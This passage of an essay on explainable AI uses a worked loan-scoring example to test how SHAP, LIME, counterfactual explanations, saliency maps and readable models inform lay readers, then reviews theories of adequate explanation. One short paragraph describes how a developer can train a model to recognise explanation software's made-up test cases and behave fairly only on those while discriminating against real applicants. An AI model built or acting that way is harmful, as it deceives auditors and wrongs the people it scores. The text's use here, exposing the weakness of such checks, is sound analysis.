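Patients rarely check a doctor's record for themselves. In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) argues that patients can reasonably rely on doctors without following their reasoning, because institutions certify doctors and can take away their licences, and because independent experts often reach the same opinion. Ross thinks people could have similar grounds for trusting opaque models. She would allow these models in important matters only when a transparent process could not do the job equally well, and when the benefits outweigh both the harm of failure and the harm of not doing the job at all.

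Medical licensing examinations test only a sample of what a doctor has to do, and examiners assume that someone who passes can also handle related cases. This assumption is riskier for a model, so it would be safer to certify a model for a particular use and test it again after each update. Ross acknowledges that methods of certifying human experts were proven over a long history that AI lacks. She tentatively suggests measuring a model's experience in epochs (complete passes through its training data) instead of years. But repeating the same examples a thousand times provides no new evidence about how the model will perform on real patients.

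Ross would also like several independent models, with different designs and different training data, to judge the same case, much as a patient gets a second opinion. Two models trained on the same biased loan records could agree and both be wrong, just as doctors who studied the same textbook can share a mistake.

Liability gives a doctor a reason to be careful and may provide compensation for a patient she injures. Zerilli and colleagues argue that machines don't need such incentives, because they have no motives that could lead them astray. But the company that sells a model may be tempted to skip a test, and an injured patient still needs compensation. With a model, liability can encourage care and provide compensation only if it falls on the people and companies responsible for the model.

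In court, lawyers can also cross-examine an expert. Bonezzi and colleagues describe the case of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in 2013 to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. He received a six-year sentence, partly because an algorithm had rated him likely to reoffend. He appealed, arguing that he could not find out how the algorithm had reached this rating because it was proprietary.

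If a psychologist had made the same assessment, Loomis's lawyer could have asked her what she relied on and why she had rated a similar defendant differently. Her answers might have been wrong, since people often don't know their own reasons, but she would have had to commit to them in public, and the lawyer could have looked for contradictions. A risk model cannot answer such questions, and a language model may give fluent answers that don't reflect how it reached its decision. With access to the risk model, though, an expert working for Loomis could have done something no lawyer can do with a psychologist, which is to enter his details again, changing one at a time, and see which changes lowered his rating. The company's secrecy prevented this, but a court could have ordered the company to allow such a test even if nobody understood the model's parameters.

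## What do common explanation methods tell a lay reader?

Most explanation methods run altered versions of a case through a model and record how the output changes. An expert who re-entered Loomis's details in the risk model, changing one at a time, would have been doing roughly the same thing by hand. The methods differ in which alterations they try and how they summarise the results, so two methods can give quite different accounts of the same decision.

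A model small enough to check on paper makes this easier to see. Suppose the bank scores each loan application with the formula

score = 10 × income (in units of £10,000) − 8 × missed payments + 2 × years in the job

and takes off another 10 points if the applicant has missed at least two payments and has spent less than two years in the job. It approves anyone who scores 20 or more. An applicant who earns £30,000, has missed two payments and has been in his job for one year scores 30 − 16 + 2 − 10 = 6, so the bank refuses him.

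We know exactly how this model works, so we can check what each explanation method would lead the applicant to believe, even though a model this simple can be explained without these methods.

### Dividing the blame

The 10-point penalty is hard for a feature attribution to divide between the missed payments and the short time in the job, because both are needed to trigger it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, handle such cases with a method called SHAP. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among members who achieve more together than apart.

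SHAP needs a reference applicant to compare the applicant with. In this example, she earns £40,000, has missed no payments and has been in her job for five years. She scores 50, which is 44 points more than he does. SHAP changes her details into his one at a time and attributes to each input the points lost when it changes. Lowering the income always removes 10 points, but the points lost from each of the other two changes depend on their order, because whichever comes later also triggers the penalty.

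| Order of changes | Income | Missed payments | Years in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments before years in the job | −10 | −16 | −18 |
| Years in the job before missed payments | −10 | −26 | −8 |
| Average over all six possible orders | −10 | −21 | −13 |

The averages in the last row are the Shapley values, and they add up to the full difference of 44 points. In general, the share of input *i* is

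φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where *M* is the number of inputs, *S* is a set of other inputs that have already changed, |*S*| is how many there are, and *v* is the score at that point. The sum covers every possible *S*, and the fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly those inputs change before *i*. With 20 inputs there are more than two billion billion orders, so programs usually estimate the average from a sample or use a shortcut.

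Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only division with three properties: the shares add up to the output, an absent input gets no share, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input matters more. The shares still depend on the reference.

Suppose the bank instead compares the applicant with someone who also earns £30,000 and has been in the job for one year, but has missed no payments. That person scores 32, and the whole 26-point difference is now attributed to the missed payments, with none left for income or years in the job. Both attributions are correct. The first explains why he scored lower than a better-paid applicant with a steady job and a clean record, and the second explains why he scored lower than someone otherwise like him who paid on time. If the bank compared him with someone who earned £20,000, his income would count in his favour. *The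 Explanation Game* (2019) notes that a share can change sign in this way, and recommends that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) also treats different references as right for different questions.

Software often compares a case with the average over many cases. The shares then explain why the output differs from the average, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there may be no real case with the average output. The average may also be the wrong comparison for someone who wants a loan. In an invented example from *Do not explain without context* (2021), most of a lender's customers have defaulted, which lowers the average score. Compared with all customers, one applicant's wages count for him and his savings against him. The shares change when he is compared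 with customers who repaid, and that comparison is more useful if he wants to know how to get credit.

A lay reader often sees only a chart of red and blue bars, and rarely hears about the assumptions behind it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, want anyone who publishes an attribution to state those assumptions, including what the input is compared with. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, stated the comparison when they explained a program that estimates cancer risk. Their charts showed the patient's values beside those of a healthy 40-year-old who doesn't smoke.

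Rago and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which resets one input to its reference value, leaves the others unchanged, and reports how the output changes. For the loan applicant and the £40,000 reference, this gives −10 for income, −26 for missed payments and −18 for years in the job. These add up to −54, although the real difference is −44, because the penalty is counted twice. In one of their examples, the program puts a patient's risk at 31.9 per cent, but the five increases listed in the explanation add up to more than 110 percentage points. Each figure is right, and the explanation includes a note that the other values are held fixed, but a patient who doesn't take in that note may well try to add the figures up.

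Members of the public and medical students felt they understood this simpler method better than SHAP and trusted it more. But when both were shown as charts, the simpler method had no clear advantage. Only its written version beat the SHAP charts. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) similarly reports that lay people found SHAP charts easier to understand with text beside them, especially text about the particular case. Both results are based on how well people felt they understood. Rago and colleagues also cite a study by Szymanski and colleagues, in which lay users preferred visual explanations but often misinterpreted them.

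Experts can struggle with the charts too. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts what explanations European data protection law calls for. One participant found a SHAP plot "too difficult for me", and others thought such plots could mislead. One still thought a plot would help a customer contest a decision by showing where to inquire further.

### A straight line through a bent model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin took a different approach a year before SHAP appeared. Their method, LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe, replaces the complicated model with a simple one that behaves similarly for cases close to the one in question. It makes up many variations on the applicant, runs them through the bank's model, and fits a weighted sum to the results. It looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

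Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*),

where *f*(*z*) is the real model's output for a variation *z*, π(*z*) is larger for variations closer to the applicant, and Ω(*g*) penalises explanations that are too complicated to read. The reader sees only the weights in *g*.

The applicant needs 14 more points, and two more years in the job are enough to get them. After one year the penalty no longer applies and he scores 18, and after two he scores 20. But for cases very close to his current one, an extra year adds 2 points, so he may conclude from that figure that he has to wait seven years.

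LIME's line is accurate near his present case, since after six more months he would score one point more. His mistake is to extend the line past the point where the model bends. If LIME used a wider neighbourhood, the line would be steeper. A line from his present score to his score after two more years rises by 7 points a year, which gives the right waiting time but greatly overstates what he would gain in the first six months. Ribeiro and colleagues intend LIME's explanations to hold only near the case, and they warn that if the model bends sharply even there, there may be no straight line that describes it faithfully. They suggest showing users how well the line fits, but a lay reader would also need to know how far from the case it stays accurate.

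LIME is more useful for exposing a model that relies on irrelevant details. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It classified 94 per cent of the test messages correctly, but LIME's explanation of one answer highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. As with the watermark on the horse pictures, a reader needs no technical training to see that something is wrong. In another experiment, non-experts could use LIME's explanations to tell which of two programs would work better on new data.

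This works because most people know what a message about religion should contain. The loan applicant has no such standard. "Years in the job" sounds like something a bank might reasonably consider, so he can't tell that the explanation leaves out the penalty.

### What would have changed the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, doubted that lay people could make sense of simplified models like LIME's and proposed counterfactual explanations instead. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 is told that he would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. He can understand this without knowing anything about how the model works.

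A program finds a counterfactual by searching for an altered case *x*′ that makes

λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

as small as possible. Here *y*′ is the output the person wants and *d* measures how far the altered case is from the real one. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to *y*′.

Any one of the following changes would have got our applicant his loan:

- one missed payment fewer (score 24)
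- an income of £44,000 (score 20)
- three years in the job (score 20)

These statements are all true and easy to understand. But if the bank mentions only the £44,000, he won't learn that it counted his missed payments against him, and he may think his income was the main reason for the refusal.

These counterfactuals also differ in how useful they are. The applicant can't undo a missed payment, though it might eventually drop off his record. He could look for a job that pays £44,000, but his time in the job would then go back to zero. He would score 44 − 16 − 10 = 18, and the bank would refuse him again even though he had done what it suggested. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes this problem. A counterfactual changes one input and holds the rest constant, but a change in someone's life often affects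 several inputs.

The applicant could simply wait two years, provided the bank still uses the same model by then. Lenders routinely retrain their models, which is why Wachter and colleagues have argued that a lender should treat a counterfactual as a promise. The applicant's easiest option may not be on the list. If he stays for one more year and gets a £2,000 raise, he scores 32 − 16 + 4 = 20. A program that tries to change as few inputs as possible would leave out this option because it changes two.

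Which change counts as smallest depends on how the program compares pounds with years. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by a measure of how much that input typically varies in the data. Without some such adjustment, the results can be absurd. When they looked for changes that would give one law student an average predicted grade, an unadjusted search raised the student's undergraduate grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, about twice the usual maximum. But adjusting to the data means that two lenders with different customers can give different advice. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the job, and another whose data make it $10,000. With the same figures in pounds, our applicant's £14,000 raise counts as 2.8 years at the first bank, which would tell him to wait two years, and as 1.4 years at the second, which would tell him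 to earn more. Neither bank's calculation accounts for how hard he would find each change.

The lender usually chooses which counterfactual to give the applicant. Barocas and colleagues note that a bank could choose the one that leads to the loan with the most profitable interest rate, without mentioning that a different change would have got the applicant a cheaper loan. A bank can also use the choice to hide discrimination. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a hypothetical woman who would have got a loan if she had earned more and worked for two more years, or if she had been a man. The lender tells her only about the income and the years of work.

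Requiring a rule for choosing the counterfactual doesn't prevent this, because the lender can pick the rule after seeing the results. In another of their examples, a woman earns €25,000 and has a temporary contract. Under one standard rule, which is to change as few details as possible, the best counterfactual raises her income slightly and changes her gender to male. Under another, which is to keep the total size of the changes as small as possible, the best counterfactual leaves her gender alone, raises her income by €1,000, makes her contract permanent and adds a year to her age. Hinns and colleagues found that even an auditor with full access to the procedure can have trouble telling that a lender has cherry-picked, so they recommend setting the procedure in advance.

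A counterfactual is more informative when it mentions a sensitive characteristic than when it doesn't. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' grades from data known to produce bias against Black students. Its counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which shows that the predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that doesn't change race doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the output. Offering several counterfactuals makes it harder to hide what a decision depended on and lets people pick a change they can make. However, Barocas and colleagues point out that enough of them would reveal the whole model, which a lender may want to keep secret.

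### Highlighted pictures

A picture can have a million pixels, so a list of each pixel's share in the output is no use to a reader. A saliency map shows these shares as colours, like the heat maps of the retina. Some methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, while others grey out one patch at a time and measure how the output changes.

If a model examined our dermatologist's patient, a map might highlight the edge of the rash. Such a map would help her notice if the model was instead relying on a ruler or a pen mark beside the rash. But it would not show whether the model relied on the edge's shape, colour or sharpness. Some properties also have no location. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no highlighted patch can explain.

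The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin compared two maps of the same photograph of a husky. One highlighted the evidence that the photograph showed a husky, and the other highlighted the evidence that it showed a flute. The two maps looked much alike. Someone who saw only the husky map would probably have found it convincing, because it highlighted the dog. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested several kinds of map by replacing a network's learned parameters with random ones. This erased what the network had learned, yet some kinds of map hardly changed, because they mostly traced edges in the picture.

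*MorphoSHAP* (2026) reports a test in which 43 people saw only the parts of a photograph that a method had marked as important, and guessed what the whole photograph showed. They were right 89.7 per cent of the time with the paper's new method and 91.7 per cent with an older one, Grad-CAM. But when they chose the best explanation, they picked the new method in 60.1 per cent of trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2 per cent, so their preferences were a poor guide to which explanations helped them guess.

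Maps that show the object score well on the guessing task, whether or not the model used the object. An accurate map of the horse model would have shown little except the watermark. It would have scored badly, because few people would have guessed "horse" from a watermark.

### Similar cases

A bank could also show the applicant other people's applications. This is close to how the dermatologist teaches her student and how the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero, and it needs no numbers or technical terms.

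Suppose the bank shows him a woman who earned £28,000, had missed one payment and had been in her job for a year. She scored 22 and got the loan. He will probably notice that she earned less than he does and correctly conclude that his second missed payment made the difference. If the bank instead shows him a man who earned £43,000, had missed two payments, had also been in his job for a year and was refused, he may decide that earning more wouldn't help. But that man scored 19 and would have got the loan if he had earned £1,000 more.

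With only one or two examples, readers have to work out which resemblance matters, and they are likely to pick whatever they already believe banks care about. The applicant gets only one letter, unlike the dermatologist's student, who sees many patients. The bank also has to decide which applicants count as similar, which again means comparing pounds with years, and it has to respect those applicants' right to privacy.

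Examples given to explain a decision can be ambiguous. They might be past cases with similar inputs, which may have played no part in the decision, or they might be the training examples that most affected it. Researchers can estimate a training example's effect by calculating how the output would change if the model had learned without it. A third option is to build a model that makes its decisions by comparison. Rudin and her colleagues made a network that identifies a bird by how closely parts of the picture resemble parts of pictures it was trained on, such as the head of a particular species. The comparison is part of the computation, so it contributes to the answer, but the network may rate two heads as similar for reasons that a viewer can't see.

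### When explanations disagree

Explanation methods can give different results even when they seem to address the same question. Sarpong and Commey describe a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks by using each method to rank the inputs by importance. The median match between rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

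*GRANITE* (2026) traces such disagreements to two main sources. The first is how a method treats inputs that act together. SHAP splits the loan penalty evenly between them, for example, while the simpler method counts it twice. The second is how a method treats inputs that are correlated in the data. If richer applicants live in certain postcodes, one version of SHAP can give the postcode a share of the score even though the model never uses it, because knowing the postcode helps to predict income. Another version gives the postcode no share. An applicant who reads the first explanation might wrongly accuse the bank of discriminating by postcode, and one who reads the second might wrongly conclude that postcode is unrelated to who gets a loan.

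Small technical choices also affect explanations. LIME generates its variations at random, so it can explain the same decision differently from one run to the next. Ribeiro and colleagues thought their method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares explanations of models that receive a raw number with explanations of models that receive it sorted into bands. In the loan model, recording time in the job only as "under two years" or "two years or more" would let LIME detect where the penalty ends, but would hide the 2 points that each year adds.

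Agreement between explanation methods is some reassurance. *XALIGN* (2026) compared LIME with two versions of SHAP on a well-known set of German credit records. The methods gave similar results for how the length and size of the loan and the state of the applicant's current account affected the decision. Elsewhere, they sometimes disagreed on whether a value counted for or against the applicant. *XALIGN* also acknowledges that methods can agree about a model that has learned something false.

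Even an accurate explanation of a model's decision might tell a loan applicant less than he thinks about why the bank's customers fail to repay. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that SHAP could give different attributions for different types of model that made the same predictions. If income and postcode are correlated closely enough, a model based on one can make the same decisions as a model based on the other, so the applicant would get the same refusal from either but a different explanation.

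Developers can make explanations misleading on purpose. LIME and common versions of SHAP run the model on made-up cases, many of which could not exist, such as a 19-year-old who has been in the same job for 15 years. Researchers have shown that a developer can train a model to recognise these cases and treat them fairly while it discriminates against real people, so the explanations look harmless. Neither an applicant nor an honest bank employee who ran the standard software on a model the bank had bought could detect this.

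### Models that people can read

Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for important decisions and use models they can read instead. If a separate explanation of a bank's model matches it for nine applicants in ten, the explanation is wrong about the other one, and nobody can tell from it which applicant that is. If it always matched the model, the bank could make its decisions with the explanation alone.

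The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee begin by accepting that a simple model is its own best explanation, but observe that complex models are often the most accurate on large modern data sets. Rudin replied that for data whose columns have a clear meaning, such as income and missed payments, carefully built simple models are often about as accurate. She cited a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again from three short rules about age, sex and previous offences. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, the proprietary program that had rated Loomis.

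Her reply is fairly convincing for loans and parole, but much less so for photographs and text. There, the raw inputs are pixels or words that mean little individually, and neural networks have done far better than models a person can read. Her bird classifier was meant to make such networks more readable, but it still relies on a network to measure similarity. Building a good simple model also takes skill and time, and a company that can charge for a secret model has little reason to publish a simple one.

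Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, share Rudin's doubts about explaining black boxes after the fact. They cite Hoffman's review of 34 explanation systems from 2019 to 2021, which found that few offered the kind of back-and-forth that most helps users understand a system. They would put more effort into having experts verify the outputs of complex models.

If the bank gave our applicant its formula, he could work out everything he learned from the other methods and a good deal more. He could discover the penalty, check what happens if he changes jobs, and find the route with the small raise. He wouldn't need the bank to choose a reference or a counterfactual for him. But he couldn't learn from the formula why the bank deducts 8 points for a missed payment, or whether it should. He would also have to do the arithmetic, and with 200 inputs he probably wouldn't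 be willing to.

People can also misread an accurate explanation of a simple model. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people explanations of two kinds of readable model. The explanations were faithful to the models, so any misunderstanding came from how participants read them. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about what it conveyed and another about what it left open. A counterfactual, for example, shows which change would reverse a decision but not which input counted most.

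People were better at understanding what an explanation told them than at recognising what it left open. They best understood a ranking of the inputs by importance and a picture of the boundary between the model's answers, but they also read too much into these most often. Counterfactuals were harder to understand but less misleading. People who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

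Making an explanation easier to read may therefore make readers more likely to misunderstand it. For each kind of explanation, the table lists what a reader would still need to know and the mistake they might make without it.

| Method | Question it answers | What it omits | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution (SHAP) | How much did each input raise or lower the score, compared with a reference? | Often the reference, and how inputs act together | "Five years in the job would have gained me 13 points." (It would have gained 18.) |
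| Local approximation (LIME) | How does the score respond to small changes near this case? | Where the approximation stops working | "I have to wait seven more years." |
| Counterfactual | What change would have reversed the decision? | Other changes that would have worked, how much each input counted, and side effects of the change | "My income was the reason, so any job that pays £44,000 will get me the loan." |
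| Saliency map | Which parts of the picture affected the output most? | What it was about those parts that mattered | "It looked at the rash, so it saw what a doctor sees." |
| Similar cases | Which other cases resemble this one? | Which resemblance matters, and whether the cases affected the decision | "He earned more and was refused too, so money wouldn't help." |
| Readable model | How does the model turn any set of inputs into a decision? | Why the weights are what they are, and whether they are fair | "I can follow the rule, so it must be a sound one." |

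## What makes an explanation adequate for a non-specialist?

An adequate explanation has to be more than true, because a bank can tell a refused applicant only true things and still leave him with the wrong idea. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things, and draws out four findings that Miller believed most AI researchers didn't know about. He thought that researchers relied on their own intuitions about good explanations, which is risky because the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps everyone else.

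People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. Miller calls the alternative they have in mind the foil. Suppose our applicant asks "Why did you refuse me?" while thinking of a colleague who earns the same, joined the firm on the same day and got a loan. The answer is then his two missed payments. But he may be thinking of his own successful application two years ago, when he had the same salary and the same missed payments but had been in his old job for three years. Then the answer is that he changed jobs. *Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that such questions are often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because the explainer only needs to know how two cases differ. The bank still has to find out which comparison the applicant means. The reference applicant that SHAP needs is in effect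 a guess at that comparison.

Explainers also pick one or two causes and leave out the rest, and listeners rarely expect more. The refusal depended on the applicant's income, the bank's cutoff and someone's decision to buy the software, but "two missed payments and a new job" would satisfy most people. Miller warns that biases affect the choice, and the influences he reviews include how unusual a cause is and whether anyone intended it. A missed payment is more unusual than an ordinary salary, so an explainer may mention it first even when the salary affected the decision more.

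Statistics make less satisfying explanations than causes do. Miller reports that people are dissatisfied with a statistical generalisation unless they also hear why it holds. The bank might tell the applicant that 30 per cent of people with his record fail to repay. It can also say what lowered his score, but it may not know why people who recently changed jobs default more often, because the model learned only the correlation.

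Miller's last finding is that explaining is social, in that explainers fit what they say to what they think the listener already believes. If a loan applicant wrongly thought his missed payments no longer counted, a loan officer who realised this would start by correcting him, which a standard letter can't do. In 2021, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that they knew of no AI system that could hold a two-way conversation about its decisions. Language models can now do this, but the explanations they give often don't match how they reached the decision.

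These findings describe what people do, including their bad habits. An explanation that names the most striking cause and agrees with what the listener already thought will seem natural even if it is wrong.

### Faithful to the model or clear to the reader

Perhaps an explanation is adequate if it correctly describes what produced the decision. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) calls this view non-pragmatic. On this view, an explanation is the correct answer to a question, regardless of who asked or whether they could follow the answer. The view obviously appeals to someone who has just been refused a loan. Fleisher points out in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) that telling an applicant his income was too low respects his right to an explanation only if his income was really the reason for the decision.

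A fully faithful explanation may be impossible for anyone to follow. A printout of the model's parameters is the extreme case, but even a modest amount of detail can make an explanation harder to understand. Phillips and colleagues cite an experiment in which people could predict a model's house-price estimates better when the model was less transparent, perhaps because the more transparent model gave them too much to take in.

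Someone who judges explanations by their faithfulness can accept one that is true but incomplete, but then needs another criterion for choosing what to leave out. A trivial detail about how the software rounds its figures is as true as the number of points deducted for missed payments, so the choice has to depend on the reader.

According to Fleisher, a person understands why a decision was made if they accept an explanation that contains information about causes and can use that information. An applicant who can recite "missed payments, new job" but can't tell whether another year in the job would help him hasn't understood much. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, give the similar example of someone who has memorised a textbook on computers but can't use it to work out that a computer stopped because its hard disk broke. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing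 understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, also define understanding by what people can do.

Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. A layperson who has learned that heat and drought make wildfires more frequent understands something, though less than a climate scientist does. This seems right, but it doesn't settle how much understanding is enough. Our applicant could learn a good deal about the bank's formula and still be unable to tell whether he has grounds for a complaint.

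### Adequate for what?

On pragmatic accounts, whether an explanation is adequate depends on what it is for. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that attempts to explain models lack a well-defined goal until we say what it means for the people concerned to understand a model or a decision. Nyrup and Robinson define a decision as explainable by an explainer to an audience to the extent that the explainer can give the audience the information they need to draw the inferences required for the purposes that matter in the context. For example, Mo understands his fridge well enough to keep food fresh. When it breaks, he says that he doesn't understand it and wishes Jill were there, because she can repair it.

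An explanation can only be adequate for a particular audience and purpose. Nyrup and Robinson discuss a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will recover consciousness within a year. It is a weighted sum of nine inputs, such as the patient's age and the activity in certain areas of the brain, and it was right in 88 per cent of cases outside its training data. Neuroscientists can compare the inputs with what they already know about those areas, so the model is highly explainable for further research. The patient's family, however, could do very little with the nine weights.

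Under Nyrup and Robinson's definition, whether a system is explainable depends on the purposes of the people discussing the question, which the audience for the explanation may not share. An applicant might only want the money, while a consumer group insists that he should be able to spot a mistake in his file. Nyrup and Robinson consider it an advantage that their definition makes such disagreements explicit.

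It also has an awkward consequence, which they accept. Suppose a model predicts that a patient won't wake from a coma, and relatives who believe in astrology ask why. If the only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, an explanation based on the position of the stars would count as good. Nyrup and Robinson reply that relatives usually need the story to be true as well, and that giving them one that is only coherent would be paternalistic and potentially manipulative. They leave open the possibility that comfort matters more in some cases, such as terminal illness.

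Their reply works better for the loan applicant than for the coma patient's relatives. If the explanation is false, almost anything the applicant might do with it will go wrong. If the bank blames his postcode when the real reason was his missed payments, he may move house for nothing. The relatives have fewer ways to act on what they hear, although a false explanation could do terrible harm if they have to decide about life support. But their reply still lets the explainer choose the purpose. A bank that writes its own letters may be content with any explanation that applicants accept without complaint.

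Knowing the purpose also helps us identify what an explanation lacks. Secrecy, technical vocabulary and complexity are familiar obstacles, and Nyrup and Robinson add two that are easier to overlook. They imagine a program that treats a traffic jam at a junction as more likely when there is activity in certain pixels of the traffic cameras' pictures. The rule is simple, but if those pixels are scattered over several cameras, it means nothing to us. If they show the turn-off onto a main road that leads to the junction, we can see why the rule works and guess when it will stop working, for instance during roadworks. If they show a car park in another part of the city, we know what the program is monitoring but not why that helps to predict jams.

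The loan applicant knows what "years in the job" means, but he may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. Making the explanation shorter or simpler wouldn't help him see it.

### Useful falsehoods

Simplified explanations of complex models are usually false in places. Rudin objected that they "must be wrong". Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, call the result "ersatz understanding", because readers think they understand the model better than they do.

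Fleisher replies that science is full of useful falsehoods. The ideal gas law says that

*PV* = *nRT*,

where *P* is the pressure of a gas, *V* its volume, *n* the amount of gas, *T* its temperature and *R* a constant. It treats the molecules as if they took up no space and never attracted each other, and no such molecules exist. The van der Waals equation corrects for this,

(*P* + *an*²/*V*²)(*V* − *nb*) = *nRT*,

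where *a* allows for the attraction and *b* for the space. But the simpler law is often close enough, and a student who learns it understands something new about gases. Biologists take greater liberties. To explain why vampire bats feed others that failed to find blood that night, they use a model in which the bats reproduce asexually and their population is infinite.

Fleisher thinks LIME can help in the same way. It sets the influence of unimportant inputs to zero, which draws attention to the few that matter. One classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and LIME revealed this mistake even though its weighted sum works nothing like the classifier. Other philosophers object that the falsehoods in a scientific model only make it convenient, and that any understanding comes from its true parts.

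Whoever is right, the comparison with science is weaker when the reader is a non-specialist. Physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, but nobody tells the applicant where LIME's straight-line approximation stops being accurate. A deliberate falsehood also works as a signal only for readers who recognise it as deliberate. A physicist who reads that molecules don't attract each other knows that the author is leaving out something unimportant, whereas an applicant who sees no bar for "postcode" on a chart will probably conclude that postcode had no effect.

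*SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) also defends simplification against Rudin, and tries to separate acceptable idealisations from deceptive explanations. A reasonable test for a lay reader is whether correcting what is false in a simplification would change what he does. The US National Weather Service's alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", an example from Phillips and colleagues, leaves out almost everything about why there is a warning, but someone who knew the rest would still take shelter. LIME's figure of 2 points a year fails the test, because our applicant would wait seven years instead of two if he relied on it.

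### Feeling that one understands

Asking people whether they understand an explanation is a poor way to find out. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out, step by step, how each one worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it was much weaker for procedures and for plain facts, such as the capitals of countries.

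(Bonezzi and colleagues used the same method to show that people overrate their understanding of judges and recruiters.)

In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues found the illusion of explanatory depth in people given explanations of AI. They showed SHAP explanations of individual decisions to people without technical training, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online, and let them form an idea of how the model worked as a whole. Participants became less confident in their understanding once the researchers examined it. Each explanation covered only one decision, and it may be easy to mistake familiarity with a few charts for knowledge of the model.

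Fleisher notes that philosophers who disagree about much else agree that understanding is not the "aha!" feeling. Researchers still often ask users how satisfied they are with an explanation, and Phillips and colleagues list several scales for this. The answers are somewhat useful, since a reader who feels lost will probably stop reading, but they can't show that a confident reader has understood anything. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, people who read too much into explanations were more confident than those who didn't.

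### NIST's principles and the human baseline

Phillips and colleagues propose four principles for AI systems that are supposed to be explainable:

- The system gives evidence or reasons for its output or for how it works.
- The people it is meant for can understand the explanation.
- The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output, and it identifies cases where its answers aren't reliable.

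A letter that gave our applicant a random reason in plain words would meet the first two of these but not the third. The last is the least familiar, and Phillips and colleagues illustrate it with a program that identifies birds. If someone shows it an apple, it should report that it can't find a bird, and if the photograph is too blurry, it should report that instead of guessing the species. The bank's model might similarly report that it was trained on very few self-employed applicants and that its score for this one is unreliable. This could be more useful to the applicant than an explanation of the score, because it would give him a reason to ask for a person to review his case.

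Accuracy and clarity can conflict. A neuroscientist describes a new finding differently to a colleague, a student and her parents, and the simpler versions leave out details that a full account would need. NIST allows for this by being flexible about how to measure accuracy, but it has no rule for how much accuracy an explanation can lose. NIST's four principles are therefore more useful as a checklist than as a pass-or-fail standard. Phillips and colleagues also found little work on how to evaluate whether systems detect their own limits. *The Right to Explanation in AI* still uses the four principles to define a good explanation.

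NIST also asks how well people meet the principles when they explain their own judgements. People readily give reasons, though putting a judgement into words can make it worse. Others often misunderstand those reasons. For example, most types of explanation that forensic scientists use with juries are misleading or easily confuse people. The reasons are also inaccurate. People are wrong, for instance, about which facial features they use to recognise someone, and Phillips and colleagues call people's explanations of their own decisions "largely unreliable". People are somewhat better at knowing their limits. They often notice when they have just made a mistake, but most misjudge how their ability compares with other people's.

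This sets a low standard for machines. A system could explain its decisions better than the average forensic scientist and still leave a jury confused. The human baseline is what courts and patients have put up with so far, which may be less than they need.

### Testing the reader

Researchers can test whether readers understand an explanation without asking them if they feel they do. Phillips and colleagues use the term "forward simulation" for a test in which the reader predicts the model's output for a new case. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees a case and its output, then predicts what the output would be if the case changed in some way. Other experimenters give people a real task and compare how quickly and accurately they do it with and without the explanation.

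Which test is appropriate depends on what the reader needs to do. The table applies this to the loan model.

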